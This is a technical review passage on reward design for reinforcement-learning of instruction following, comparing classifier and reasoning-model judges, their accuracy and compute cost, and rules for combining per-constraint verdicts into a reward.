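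There is a clear case for checking hard constraints with code. QwQ-32B did particularly badly on keywords and length, which Peng and colleagues attribute to language models' trouble with counting. The case for using reasoning to judge soft constraints is much weaker. QwQ-32B beat the ordinary model by 11.8 points on hard constraints but by only 2.8 on soft ones, the only kind that VerIF asks it to judge. Similarly, replacing QwQ-32B with the ordinary model in training lowered performance far more on IFEval than on CFBench. Reasoning may help a judge most with counting, which a program does better. However, IFBench covers only two types of soft constraint, style and content, and the ordinary model's larger size may partly make up for its lack of reasoning.

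Training also worked better when code, rather than the classifier, checked the hard constraints. When Ren and colleagues had the classifier score those as well, the policy's IFEval score fell by 4.2 points and its Collie score fell by 6.9 to 20.1, five points below the untrained policy. Collie's constraints involve counting words and sentences, so a classifier that counts badly may have rewarded responses that broke them. Ren and colleagues do not say whether code still checked the hard constraints in the runs with QwQ-32B and the other scorers. If it did not, some of the differences between cells could be due to how well each scorer counts.

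### Why separate checks might be more reliable

The classifier was 85.3% accurate on Ren and colleagues' test set. If a request has five soft constraints, and the classifier judges each with that accuracy and makes independent errors, it will judge all five correctly for about 45% of drafts (0.853⁵).

Averaging limits the effect of wrong verdicts. In another 39% of cases, exactly one verdict is wrong, which moves the average by 0.2. If one draft meets all five constraints and another misses one, the better draft gets more yes verdicts 59% of the time, the two tie 28% of the time, and the worse draft gets more 13% of the time. Over many groups, this is enough for the policy to learn from.

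Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule for weighted criteria. If each verdict has an independent error with variance s², the error in the weighted average has variance

s² / M_eff, where M_eff = (w_1 + … + w_M)² / (w_1² + … + w_M²)

With equal weights, M_eff is the number of criteria. If one of five criteria has a weight of 4 and the others have a weight of 1, M_eff is 3.2, so weighting one criterion heavily removes part of the benefit.

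The rule depends on independence. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of an equally weighted average of K verdicts becomes

s² × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

With ρ at 0.3, five verdicts are about as good as 2.3 independent ones, and adding constraints can never bring the variance below 0.3s². A scorer biased toward long, formal answers, for example, might make a shared error by passing a stiff poem on several constraints at once. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes errors that affect every draft in a group equally, so scoring every draft equally harshly on tone does no harm. A bias toward long drafts doesn't cancel out, because drafts differ in length.

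Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that correlated and systematic errors do not average out, and they have not measured how reliable their judge is. They also did not train a policy with a single overall score for comparison, so their good results don't test the argument.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, make a different argument, which they call criterion dilution. They consider a judge that compares two responses. Asked about one criterion, it prefers the better response with a probability that depends on the gap between them on that criterion. Asked about the whole rubric, it responds to a weighted sum of all the gaps, in which this criterion has a weight of α. They measure what a verdict reveals by its Fisher information, which is higher when the verdict allows a more precise estimate of the gap. The ratio is

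I_whole / I_single = α² × [p_whole(1 − p_whole)] / [p_single(1 − p_single)]

where each p is the probability that the judge prefers the first response. When both probabilities are near one half, the fraction on the right is about 1. With K equally weighted criteria, α is 1/K, so the overall verdict carries 1/K² of the information about each criterion. For five criteria that is 4%.

This overstates what splitting does for GRPO, which receives only the average of the separate verdicts. Under the same assumptions, an average of K independent verdicts keeps 1/K of the information about each criterion. With five criteria, splitting therefore keeps five times as much information as a single overall verdict, but it also uses five verdicts. Asking for an overall verdict five times and averaging the answers would do equally well if their errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since a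 judge that misreads a poem once is likely to misread it again. The formula also assumes that the judge is equally sensitive to a gap whether the question is narrow or broad. If narrow questions make a judge more accurate, splitting has a further advantage, but only an experiment can show whether they do.

Motwani and colleagues' results are mixed. On short fiction, a policy trained with absolute scores on gradually introduced criteria beat the base model in 55.7% of comparisons, while one trained with a single score for the whole rubric beat it in 57.5%. On health questions, the first policy's score improved by 13.4 points and the second's by 8.3. They point out that it is easier to verify health criteria, such as whether a response lists a treatment's side effects, than whether a story has a clear plot. By that reasoning, splitting should help more when checking whether a response suits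 its audience's reading level than whether its tone is playful. Introducing the criteria gradually could also explain the differences between the two policies.

### Tests of single verdicts

Three benchmarks from 2026 test judges on individual constraints, which measures accuracy more directly than rankings do. For *SEQUOR* (2026), researchers paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks. They had Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 write two answers to each pair, one instructed to satisfy the constraint and one to violate it. The prompt determines the label, as with Ren and colleagues' pseudo-labels. But the negative answer comes from a prompt that demands a violation, so a poem labelled "not playful" is unlikely to be playful by accident. The researchers also inspected some answers by hand.

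All four judges, including a reasoning and a non-reasoning version of the same Qwen3 model, were better at detecting violations than at confirming that an answer met its constraint. But in Wen and colleagues' tests, judges missed many violations. Deliberate violations are probably more obvious than those a policy makes while trying to comply, such as using the word "perspicacious" once in a children's poem. Results on *SEQUOR* may therefore overstate how well a judge would score a policy during training.

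*IF-RewardBench* (2026) uses ordinary model responses to 842 instructions, with human labels for every constraint. The responses met 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge that always answered yes would be right about three quarters of the time. Because this makes overall accuracy a poor measure, the benchmark reports separate F1 scores for constraints met and constraints broken. People scored 0.923 on constraints met but only 0.744 on constraints broken, so even human judgments of violations are far from perfect.

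If the classifier's 85.3% accuracy held for both met and broken constraints, and it scored responses that met 74.6% of their constraints, its F1 would be about 0.90 on constraints met and 0.75 on constraints broken, close to the human figures. A third of the failures it reported would still be false alarms. It might do worse on real *IF-RewardBench* responses, because its test data came from the same source as its training data.

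*MCJudgeBench*, which builds on ComplexBench and InFoBench, found that judges' performance varies substantially from one constraint to another, which overall scores don't show. It also tests whether a judge's verdicts stay the same under changes that should not affect them. Ren and colleagues report only the classifier's overall accuracy, 85.3%. The classifier could be fairly good at judging every type of constraint, or excellent on output formats and barely better than chance on tone.

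### One model in all four cells

A better experiment would build all four scorers from the same base model, for example one with 7 billion parameters, and train them on the same responses and human-checked labels. Two would judge each constraint separately, and two would judge the whole response. In each pair, one would write its reasoning first and the other would answer immediately. All four would return a probability of "yes", so no scorer had a finer scale than another. Programs would check the hard constraints in every run. Each scorer would then provide the reward for training the same policy several times with different random seeds. The experiment would also compare each scorer's verdicts with human labels on responses that none of the scorers had seen.

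A fifth scorer should read all the constraints in one pass but return a separate verdict on each. Comparing it with the scorers that check one constraint at a time would show whether narrow questions make a judge more accurate, and comparing it with the scorers that return a single verdict would show how much the policy gains from a more detailed reward.

IF-CRITIC's training critiques may already contain much of the training data, since they give an explanation and a 0 or 1 label for every constraint. The explanations could train the scorers that reason, and the labels alone could train the others. For a whole-response verdict, the label would be 1 only if every constraint had a 1.

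## What the verdicts cost in computation

When both models checked constraints one at a time, QwQ-32B trained a better policy than the classifier, so the argument for the classifier depends heavily on its speed. Ren and colleagues measured the classifier as more than 100 times as fast as QwQ-32B. A whole training run speeds up by much less, because each step includes other work and a judge becomes far more efficient when it handles hundreds of responses at once.

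### Reading in parallel, writing one token at a time

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A classifier only reads a finished response, so it can process all the tokens in parallel. A judge also writes an answer, which it has to generate one token at a time. The judge is often also the larger model. *RL in the Wild* (2025) explains that some researchers use a stronger, often larger, model as the judge to avoid training a reward model.

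As a rough rule, a model performs two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. Suppose the policy writes a 1,000-token response to an instruction with five constraints of 30 tokens each. For each constraint, a classifier with 7 billion parameters reads 1,030 tokens. A judge with 32 billion parameters reads the same 1,030 tokens and writes 2,000 more. For all five constraints, the operations come to

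- classifier: 5 × 1,030 × 2 × 7 billion ≈ 7.2 × 10¹³
- judge: 5 × 3,030 × 2 × 32 billion ≈ 9.7 × 10¹⁴

The judge needs about 13 times as many operations, a factor of 4.6 for its size and 2.9 for the tokens it writes.

The difference in time can be much larger. An Nvidia A100 GPU can perform up to about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and read up to about 2 × 10¹² bytes of memory a second. At those rates, it could run the five classifier checks in about 0.24 seconds. The judge's parameters take up 64 billion bytes at two bytes each, and the GPU has to read all of them for every token the judge writes. That takes 32 milliseconds per token, or 64 seconds for 2,000 tokens. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.2 milliseconds, so the GPU spends over 99% of the time waiting for memory.

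If the five judge calls run together, they share each reading of the parameters and still take about 64 seconds. That is roughly 270 times as long as the classifier takes, although the calls need 13 times as many operations. Adding more calls adds little time until about 150 are running at once, when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Each call needs its own memory, so one GPU may not have room for that many. *LlamaRL* (2025), a paper on a system for large-scale reinforcement learning, also notes that processing time per sample tends to fall as batches grow. A judge's speed is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size.

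### The measured times

Ren and colleagues timed each scorer on groups of responses to the same instruction. An instruction with five constraints has five responses, so checking every constraint on every response takes 25 verdicts. An instruction with four constraints apparently has four responses and takes 16 verdicts.

| Scorer | Four constraints | Five constraints |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, each constraint | 25.3 s | 37.1 s |
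| QwQ-32B, whole response | 23.0 s | 35.7 s |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 5.2 s | 7.4 s |
| 7B Bradley-Terry model | 0.3 s | 0.4 s |
| 7B classifier | 0.2 s | 0.3 s |

On five constraints, the classifier is about 124 times faster than QwQ-32B checking each one. From rounding alone, the ratio could be anywhere from about 106 to 148, because the classifier's 0.3 seconds could be anything from 0.25 to 0.35. IF-Verifier-7B is the same size as the classifier but takes 25 times as long, which gives an idea of how much time generating text adds. QwQ-32B takes five times as long as IF-Verifier-7B, close to the ratio of their sizes.

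Ren and colleagues do not report the hardware or batch size for these timings, which makes the ratios hard to apply elsewhere. QwQ-32B averaged 1.5 seconds per verdict. A model of its size cannot write long reasoning that fast when it handles one verdict at a time, so it probably handled several together. In the classifier's 0.3 seconds per verdict, one A100 can read at most 260 tokens, so either the responses were short or the classifier ran on several GPUs. During training, Distill-Qwen-7B's responses settled just below 950 tokens, so checking them may take several times longer than the table shows. The Bradley-Terry time is also odd, because that model reads only five texts per group and should be faster than a classifier that reads 25.

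Peng and colleagues timed QwQ-32B as a judge during training. On eight H800 GPUs, it took about 180 seconds to produce rewards for the 512 responses in a training step, roughly 80% of the step's total time. IF-Verifier-7B took 120 seconds on a single GPU. The smaller judge cut the waiting time by only a third, but it cut GPU time by more than nine tenths, from 2.8 GPU-seconds per response to 0.23.

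The small-group timings are a poor guide to these figures. The 512 responses amount to about 102 groups of five. At 35.7 seconds per group, QwQ-32B would have needed about an hour, but it took three minutes. Newer GPUs, more of them and larger batches may all have contributed to this twentyfold difference. At 0.3 seconds per group, the classifier would need about 31 seconds, which would make it about six times as fast as QwQ-32B rather than 124 times. It might also gain from larger batches, and it might use far fewer GPUs.

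### How the cost grows with the number of constraints

A scorer that checks constraints separately does twice as much computation when the number of constraints doubles. Most of a classifier's computation is repeated, since it processes the same 1,000-token response each time and only the 30-token constraint changes.

The classifier can usually avoid this repetition if the prompt puts the response before the constraint. In most language models, the internal results for a token depend only on the tokens before it, so the classifier can process the response once, store the results and reuse them for every constraint. If the constraint comes first, it changes the results for every token of the response, and the classifier has to process the response again for each constraint. The table continues the example above and gives the operations per response in units of 10¹³.

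| Scorer | 5 constraints | 20 constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, constraint before response | 7.2 | 28.8 |
| Classifier, response before constraint, with reuse | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Judge, separate call for each constraint | 97 | 388 |
| Judge, one call with 400 tokens of reasoning per constraint | 20 | 61 |

If the classifier processes the response once and reuses that work for each constraint, four times as many constraints require only about 40% more computation. Ren and colleagues describe joining "the response and its associated constraint", but their printed training examples put the constraint first. If the real prompts do too, the classifier can't reuse its work on the response, and changing the order would require retraining. Putting the response first could also reduce accuracy, because the classifier would process the response before the constraint. Ren and colleagues did not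 compare the two orders.

Reuse helps a judge less, because the judge generates most of its tokens itself. In the five-constraint example, reuse would cut the judge's operations by about a quarter. This saving is still easy to get with a prompted judge, which needs no retraining. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds each judge prompt from the instruction, the response and one criterion. If the parts appear in that order, only the short criterion at the end changes from call to call.

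In the table, checking all the constraints in a single call saves much more, because the judge writes 2,000 tokens in total instead of 2,000 for each constraint. But in Ren and colleagues' timings, judging the whole response was only 4% faster than judging each constraint. A judge may write just as much either way if it works through every constraint before giving its verdict. The Kendall's tau for the whole-response row also suggests that this row may come from separate checks, in which case the 4% doesn't show how much a single call saves.

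### Costs before training starts

The classifier must first be trained. Ren and colleagues trained theirs on eight A100s, with three passes over 14,058 examples. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, because the model also has to compute how to change its parameters. If each example had 1,030 tokens, training would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, equal to about 9,400 of the judge calls in the example. A judge that checked five constraints separately on each of Peng and colleagues' 512 responses per training step would make that many calls in fewer than four steps.

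The computation used to train the classifier still matters for a single short run. Ren and colleagues trained some policies for 260 steps with a batch size of 96. If that number counts instructions, each with five responses, the classifier made about 150,000 checks of soft constraints per run. These checks would take about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, not much more than training the classifier. With that training included, the judge would need about 7 times as many operations as the classifier, instead of 13 times. But Ren and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen classifier for five policies, so its training is shared among them.

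A distilled judge can take longer to produce a net saving in GPU time. QwQ-32B wrote about 130,000 checks for IF-Verifier-7B, which would take about 100 GPU-hours at the 2.8 GPU-seconds per response measured during training. Judging responses for 200 training steps takes about 80 GPU-hours with QwQ-32B and about 7 with IF-Verifier-7B, so the smaller judge begins to save GPU time overall only in the second 200-step run, even without counting the GPU time used to fine-tune it.

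Writing a checklist also takes computation, but a model has to write each one only once. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to write a rubric for each prompt before training, then reuses it for every response and every later run. Grading usually takes far more computation than writing the list. In the checklist method RLCF, for example, the judge scores each of two responses 25 times on every question, so a list of four questions requires 200 sampled scores.

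### Making a judge cheaper

Sampling fewer scores is the simplest way to reduce computation. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues measured how long a 72-billion-parameter judge took to grade their data on a machine with eight H100 GPUs.

| Scores sampled per question | Grading time |
|---|---|
| 3 | 32 hours |
| 5 | 40 hours |
| 10 | 72 hours |
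| 25 | 92 hours |

Sampling 25 scores instead of 3 takes less than three times as long, presumably because the judge processes each prompt once and can generate all its scores together. Five samples take 57% less time than 25. The trained policies did about equally well on IFEval and InFoBench regardless of the number of samples. On FollowBench, using fewer than 25 made the gains less consistent, with significant losses on content and situation constraints. Extra samples seem to matter most for ambiguous constraints, which are also the ones that most need a model to judge them.

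Even 32 hours is much longer than the roughly three hours it took to train the policy by DPO on the same kind of machine. OpenAI's grader for its safety rules uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of sampling an answer. A prompted model used this way needs almost as little computation as a classifier of the same size, but it can't write out its reasoning.

Weng and colleagues grade with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a judge that activates only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. In the example above, five calls to such a judge would take about 9.1 × 10¹³ operations, only a quarter more than the dense 7-billion-parameter classifier. The comparison with QwQ-32B, a dense model from early 2025, therefore exaggerates how much computation a reasoning judge needs. The classifier would still be faster, because the judge writes its tokens one after another.

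Asynchronous scoring reduces waiting because the judge scores finished responses while the policy is still writing others. The amount of work stays the same. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports the time per training step for a method with an extra scoring stage.

| Model in training | Without extra scoring | Scoring afterwards | Asynchronous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
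| 7 billion parameters | 156 s | 289 s | 196 s |
| 32 billion parameters | 655 s | 874 s | 766 s |

Overlapping the work removed 70% of the added time for the smaller model and about half for the larger one. It would help VerIF less, because scoring takes 180 seconds and everything else takes 45. Even perfect overlap would only shorten a step from 225 seconds to 180, a 20% reduction.

Asynchronous scoring can also waste GPUs if some of them are used only for scoring. *RollPacker* (2025) found that a GPU reserved for a 7-billion-parameter judge used only about 22.6% of its processing capacity on average, because the judge usually received small batches. *RollPacker* therefore runs the judge on the same GPUs as the policy. In *StageBreaker* (2026), which deals with training on video, the scoring GPUs were busy for only 36% of each step. Because those GPUs could not be used for anything else,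 asynchronous scoring made training 20% to 29% slower when the total number of GPUs was fixed.

### What a faster scorer saves over a whole run

If scoring takes up a share s of each step and a new scorer is k times faster, the whole step becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

With s at 0.8, as in VerIF, a scorer 124 times faster would make each step 4.8 times faster, and an instantaneous one would make it 5 times faster. With the more cautious estimate of 31 seconds for the classifier, a step would fall from 225 seconds to 76. In the 32-billion-parameter example above, scoring afterwards takes a quarter of the step, so removing it would make training only 1.33 times faster. Scoring's share of the step tends to be small when the policy is large or writes long responses, because generating and training on those responses then takes most of the time.

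At these step times, a 200-step VerIF run on a policy of 7 or 8 billion parameters takes 12.5 hours with QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and would take about 4 hours with the classifier. A laboratory training one final model might accept the extra eight hours for a more accurate judge, but using that judge to compare twenty training setups one after another would add a week.

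## How the verdicts combine into a reward

GRPO needs one number per response, so a scorer that checks constraints separately also needs a rule for combining its verdicts. Ren and colleagues use a plain average,

reward = (r_1 + … + r_k) / k

where r_i is a program's 0 or 1 if constraint i is hard, and the classifier's probability if it is soft. The draft of the cat poem has its title and keeps to the sentence limit but contains a comma, and the classifier gives it 0.90 for tone and 0.30 for audience. Its reward is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0.90 + 0.30) / 5 = 0.64. Deleting the comma would raise this to 0.84. An all-or-nothing reward would be 0 both before and after the deletion, because the draft still has an unsuitable word.

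### Partial credit or none

Suppose a policy writes four drafts for an instruction with four constraints, and the drafts meet one, two, two and three of them. Averaging the verdicts gives the drafts advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, while an all-or-nothing reward gives every draft 0, so the policy learns nothing from them.

How often every draft in a group gets the same reward depends on how good the policy already is. The table shows the share of groups where this happens, assuming five drafts per group, five constraints that the policy meets independently of one another, and a scorer that makes no mistakes.

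| Chance of meeting each constraint | No signal, all-or-nothing | No signal, average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 40% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 8% | 8% |

When a draft has a 70% chance of meeting each constraint, it meets all five about 17% of the time, so about 40% of groups contain no perfect draft. At 90%, the two rules give no signal for about the same share of groups, mostly because all five drafts are perfect. Larger groups also help. With 16 drafts and a 70% chance, only about 5% of groups give no all-or-nothing signal. Real failures cluster in difficult instructions, so an all-or-nothing reward would probably give no signal for more groups than the table suggests, and those would be the groups where the model has the most left to learn.

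The argument for an all-or-nothing reward is that users want every constraint met. Under averaging, a policy that always meets four of five constraints but never the fifth earns a mean reward of 0.80. A policy that meets all five in 60% of its responses and two in the rest earns 0.76, so averaging favours the first policy even though it never does everything the user asked. Averaging also lets success on easy constraints make up for failure on a hard one.

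Scoring errors affect the two rules differently. The table again uses a scorer with the classifier's 85.3% accuracy and independent errors. The scorer compares a draft that meets all five constraints with one that meets only four.

| Rule | Better draft scores higher | Tie | Worse draft scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of yes-or-no verdicts | 59% | 28% | 13% |
| All-or-nothing | 42% | 54% | 4% |

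The all-or-nothing reward separates the drafts less often, but it is right more often when it does. This advantage disappears when the drafts meet fewer constraints. If one draft meets three constraints and the other meets two, the averages behave exactly as before, while the all-or-nothing reward ties 98% of the time.

The available training results mostly favour averaging, even on the measure that an all-or-nothing reward is supposed to improve. With QwQ-32B as the judge, training produced a better policy when the reward averaged separate verdicts on each constraint than when it used one verdict on the whole response. Dash and colleagues found the same with their smaller verifier, but not with the larger one. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the combination rule, because the judge assessed each constraint separately in one case and the whole response in the other. A cleaner test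 would combine the same separate verdicts both ways.

Verifier accuracy matters more when one wrong verdict can cancel the whole reward. He and colleagues report that ablations supported both their trained rubric verifier and their reward design. Llama 4 Maverick's gain on AdvancedIF reflects both, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Multiplying the probabilities is a possible compromise. OpenAI's grader for safety rules does this to score an "ideal" response. If its comma were removed, the cat draft would earn 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27. Replacing "perspicacious" might then raise the audience score to 0.80 and the reward to 0.72. The product estimates the chance that a draft meets every constraint, and it still rises when the draft does better on a soft constraint. But breaking a hard constraint makes the product 0, so multiplying doesn't help a policy that rarely gets all the hard constraints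 right. Training could also begin with an average and switch to all-or-nothing once the policy meets most constraints, since few groups would lose their signal by then.

### Probabilities, yes or no, and partly met

The reward can average either the classifier's raw probabilities or those probabilities rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding would change the cat draft's reward only from 0.64 to 0.60, but it would also make many drafts tie. For example, two poems with tone scores of 0.55 and 0.95 would both count as playful.

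Ren and colleagues trained Distill-Qwen-7B both ways.

| Benchmark | Probabilities | 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.7 | 69.9 |
| CFBench | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| FollowBench | 49.1 | 47.1 |
| ComplexBench | 60.7 | 58.7 |
| Collie | 27.0 | 26.9 |
| WritingBench | 5.6 | 5.5 |

They attribute the difference to denser supervision. The IFEval gap is only about ten prompts, and each column comes from one training run. Still, rounding did not raise the score on any of the six benchmarks.

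Ranking tests provide stronger evidence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* compares rules on PointRubric, a dataset with a correct label for every criterion, where the better response is the one that satisfies more criteria. With Mistral-7B as the judge, averaging probabilities ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.1% for averaging yes-or-no verdicts. With Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and larger model, the figures were 96.9% and 91.0%. Ties count as errors here, which explains much of the gap, but ties also give GRPO no learning signal. Probabilities seem to matter most when the judge is weak, which is a reason to use them with a small classifier.

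A third option is to let the judge say that a response partly meets a constraint. *ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this for long writing tasks, such as a 3,000-word story with a surprise ending in the style of O. Henry. A model writes a checklist for each instruction, and a judge rates every item as fully met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0).

ACE-RL averages these ratings, then averages the result with a separate length score. The length score is 1 if the response is close enough to the target length and falls exponentially as the length moves further away. Length therefore makes up half the reward. Instructions have 5.48 checklist items on average, so length typically counts as much as five or six items combined.

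On WritingBench, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 57.0 to 78.6 with this reward and to 70.3 with a judge that rated overall quality. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 44.6 to 75.7 with this reward and to 61.3 with the judge. These gains are large, but the two rewards differ in both the checklist and the rating scale, so the comparison cannot show whether the middle rating helps.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

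A plain average gives every constraint the same weight, but that does not give every constraint the same influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines the reward gain of a criterion as

gain = average score when met − average score when not met

Suppose the classifier gives a solemn poem 0.05 for tone and 0.40 for audience, and a playful poem 0.95 for tone and 0.60 for audience. The tone score rises by 0.90 and the audience score by 0.20, so tone has 4.5 times the influence on the reward.

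Averaging the classifier's probabilities can reverse the ranking of two drafts even if the classifier is right about every constraint. For example, with three constraints, the classifier might score the tone constraint 0.95 when it is met and 0.05 when it is missed, and each of the other two 0.60 when met and 0.40 when missed. A draft that meets only the tone constraint then averages (0.95 + 0.40 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.58. A draft that misses the tone but meets the other two averages (0.05 + 0.60 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.42, so it gets the lower reward despite meeting more constraints.

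Ren and colleagues' reward probably contains an imbalance of this kind. A program that checks a hard constraint correctly has a gain of 1. A classifier trained on noisy pseudo-labels has a lower gain, even if it perfectly separates responses that meet a constraint from those that don't. In the earlier calculation, such a classifier returned about 0.73 for responses that met the constraint and 0.22 for the rest, a gain of 0.51. A hard constraint would then count about twice as much as a soft one. A ban on political topics, which nearly every poem meets anyway, would have a gain close to 0.

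The difference between two rewards splits exactly into three parts:

reward_i − reward_j = B + G + E

B is the difference there would be if every criterion had the average gain. G is the effect of the unequal gains, and E is the remaining noise in the scores. In the example, the average gain is 0.43 and the better draft meets one more constraint, so B is 0.43 / 3 = +0.14. G is −0.31, which outweighs B. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the raw scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when G favoured the better response and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

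Rescaling every criterion so that its average score is 0 when unmet and 1 when met made rankings worse, even with the correct labels to calibrate it. The share of groups that Mistral-7B ranked perfectly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% with raw scores and from 74.6% to 71.7% with probabilities. Stretching a gain of 0.20 to 1 also makes the random fluctuations in that score five times larger. A low gain often means that the judge can't tell the responses apart, in which case it is reasonable to give its verdict less influence.

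The paper's own remedy, Dual-Center Clipping, limits extreme scores and leaves the rest alone. It starts from each criterion's log-odds,

D = log P(yes) − log P(no)

For the classifier, this is simply the logit for "met" minus the logit for "not met", or 2.2 for the cat draft's tone and −0.85 for its audience. Clipping then takes three steps:

1. Pool the scores of all drafts on all criteria and split them into a low and a high cluster.
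2. Take the median of each cluster.
3. Replace any score below the lower median or above the upper one with that median, then average.

If the medians are −4 and 5, a score of 12 counts as 5, so one very confident verdict can no longer outweigh several moderate ones.

This method ranked slightly more groups perfectly than any other method compared, and the difference was larger in training. After GRPO with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, Mistral-7B's WritingBench scores, averaged over three runs, were as follows.

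| Reward | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 43.3 |
| Average of raw scores | 45.8 |
| Average of probabilities | 48.5 |
| Average of clipped scores | 52.2 |

The standard deviations across runs are below half a point, so the combining rule clearly made a difference here. But the training prompts had 31 or 32 criteria each, and an instruction with five constraints gives a rule far fewer verdicts to combine. Ren and colleagues' classifier could use clipped scores without retraining, but the rule would need to put the programs' 0s and 1s on the same scale as those scores.

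### Choosing weights

A weighted criterion's influence is its weight times its gain, but weights that express only importance don't account for the gain. On PointRubric, the dataset's official importance weights reduced the share of perfectly ranked groups in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. This test was biased against importance weights, because the correct ranking counted satisfied criteria without regard to importance. Weights from a small network trained on labelled rankings helped in nine of the ten settings, usually by less than two points, but training the network requires the kind of labels that Ren and colleagues' method was designed to avoid.

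Weighting also works poorly when objectives differ in difficulty. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that if one objective is much easier than the others, a policy often concentrates on it whatever the weights. The paper recommends making the easy reward conditional on the hard one. For example, the policy would earn credit for avoiding commas only if the poem also suits a six-year-old. In the paper's experiments, this improved the prioritized objective more than a larger weight did. However, conditioning brings back part of the all-or-nothing problem, because a poem wrongly judged unsuitable for a six-year-old also loses its credit for avoiding commas.

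### When one criterion depends on another

Some criteria mean little unless another one is met. If a user asks for ten titles of eight words each, a checker could pass a response with no titles on the length criterion, because it contains no title of the wrong length. A flat sum would then give the response credit for meeting that criterion. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for such cases called GEAR (Graphical Event Aggregation for Rubric rewards).

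Before training, a model links the criteria of each rubric in a graph. A link runs from a "parent" criterion to a "child" that depends on it, and has one of three types. A weak prerequisite lets the child keep 60% of its score if the parent fails, a strong prerequisite 20%, and an activation condition nothing. During training, a judge scores every criterion separately, and GEAR works down the graph with

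q_i = p_i × product over parents j of [q_j + (1 − q_j) × λ_ji]

where p_i is the judge's score, q_i is the adjusted score and λ_ji is the share that survives a failed parent. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the total of the positive weights.

Suppose an instruction asks for a playful poem about a cat. The classifier isn't given the full instruction, so it might score a playful poem about a dog 0.90 for tone. If topic is a strong prerequisite for tone and the dog poem scores 0.10 for topic, its tone score falls to 0.90 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2) = 0.25. A cat poem that also starts at 0.90 for tone but scores 0.95 for topic ends up with a tone score of 0.86.

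Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO on medical, writing and legal tasks, three times for each rule. The table gives average scores over the three benchmarks.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating (a failed parent cancels the child) | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Flat sum, with conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
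| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gating uses the same graph as GEAR but does worse than ignoring the graph. Lv and colleagues, who used an 8-billion-parameter model as the judge during training, suggest that hard gating discards valid credit when the judge makes mistakes. Any all-or-nothing reward that relies on a noisy judge should have the same weakness.

GEAR also removes a good deal of valid credit. Where the judge passed both parent and child, GEAR kept only 27% of the child's score on average, though it kept 65% in a smaller set of cases labelled by people. One experiment suggests that GEAR doesn't help just by giving dependent criteria less weight. On the medical benchmark, a graph with the same number and types of links in random places scored 55.8, below the flat sum's 56.7, while the real graph scored 62.9. People also preferred responses from the policy trained with GEAR in 72.9% of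 comparisons, excluding ties.

The medical rubrics averaged about 11 criteria and 11 links between them. A typical user's constraints are fewer and less connected. For example, a ban on commas does not depend on a playful tone. GEAR would therefore probably help less with them. Writing the conditions into the criteria achieved about half of GEAR's gain without a graph. A constraint-wise classifier could do the same by checking for "a playful poem about a curious cat" instead of "a playful tone".

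### Verdicts as answers to a test

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing. In item response theory, each question on a test has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. They treat a response as the candidate and the criteria as questions. The chance that a response of quality z meets criterion k is

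P(met) = Φ(a_k × (z − b_k))

where b_k is the difficulty, a_k is the discrimination and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. A small network predicts a_k and b_k from the prompt and the text of the criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the most probable value of z given all the verdicts, assuming beforehand that quality follows a normal distribution around 0.

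Two drafts that meet the same number of constraints can therefore earn different rewards. One case has three constraints with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, a discrimination of 1 for each, and a prior variance of 1.

| Constraints met | Reward |
|---|---|
| Only the easiest | −0.34 |
| Only the hardest | −0.25 |
| The two hardest | +0.25 |
| The two easiest | +0.34 |

Among drafts that meet two constraints, the one that fails the easiest constraint gets a lower reward because, under the model, failing an easy constraint is strong evidence of low quality. The rule therefore does not simply give a higher reward for meeting difficult constraints.

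With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, this reward raised the average share of criteria met across four datasets by 1.7 points compared with GRPO on ordinary rubric points. With two other policies, it made almost no difference (−0.2 and +0.1). Each result comes from a single training run, so the 1.7-point gain needs to be replicated.

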